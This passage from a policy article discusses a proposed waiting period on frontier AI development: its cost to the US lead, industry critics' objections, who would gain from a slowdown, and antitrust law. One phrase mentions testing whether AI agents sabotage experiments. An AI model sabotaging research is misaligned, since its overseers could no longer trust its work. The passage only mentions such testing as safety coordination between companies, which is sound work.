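How much of its lead the United States would lose to a waiting period depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If each model makes research 1.25 times as fast, three 90-day waits would set an American laboratory back about 54 days, less than a third of a six-month lead. If each model doubles the speed of research, the same waits would set it back 135 days, about three quarters of the lead. The United States could therefore adopt the rule alone at first, but would need Chinese participation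 most when automated research became powerful.

Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer matters because someone who objects only to pausing without other countries should put much more effort into verification, while someone who values AI's benefits too much to pause at all would use verification for a milder agreement.

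### Who would gain

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubts that the industry needs to slow down together. He thinks laboratories should police themselves without seeking permission or forming a cartel, and he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly support his view, since both companies stopped work without a law or agreement requiring it.

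A company's restraint doesn't bind its competitors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and one of its executives had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research, Outlook India reports. Withholding capabilities would protect people from misuse but wouldn't slow RSI.

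Other critics suspect that the leading companies would benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He opposes letting the industry regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the start-up Argil, distrusts the regulators. He argues that large companies with many lawyers would shape the rules to keep others out, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping officials honest once they have the power to order a shutdown.

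Whether a slowdown favours the leading laboratory depends on the rule. A cap that froze every laboratory at its present level would preserve Anthropic's position, but a waiting period triggered by advancing the frontier would weaken the leader's position, because a follower could keep catching up in the meantime. An expensive licence would hurt small companies most, so rules should apply only to the few laboratories that train the most capable models. Le Pogam's objection to unchecked officials is harder to answer, but a law could require the agency to publish its reasons, set an expiry date for each extension, and let companies appeal to a court.

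### Competition law

Rivals that agree to limit what they produce normally risk breaking competition law, even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society claimed that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that it couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

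Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the laboratories worry about attracting scrutiny from American and foreign regulators, and that Anthropic had asked regulators which forms of safety coordination they would permit.

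The risk depends on what the companies agree to. Sharing a method for testing whether agents sabotage experiments is much easier to defend than a joint promise to postpone new models, which would deprive customers of better products. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by making a promise on its own in its charter. It commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building AGI (AI that can match people at most work) before OpenAI does, although assisting the project might still require an agreement.

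A law would remove most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey the same legal limit aren't conspiring. Laboratories can also lobby for such a law together, which American courts generally protect, so the employees' letter was a legally safe first step. The Defense Production Act could allow faster action. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It could do the same for a temporary limit on automated AI research, but only if the president wanted one.
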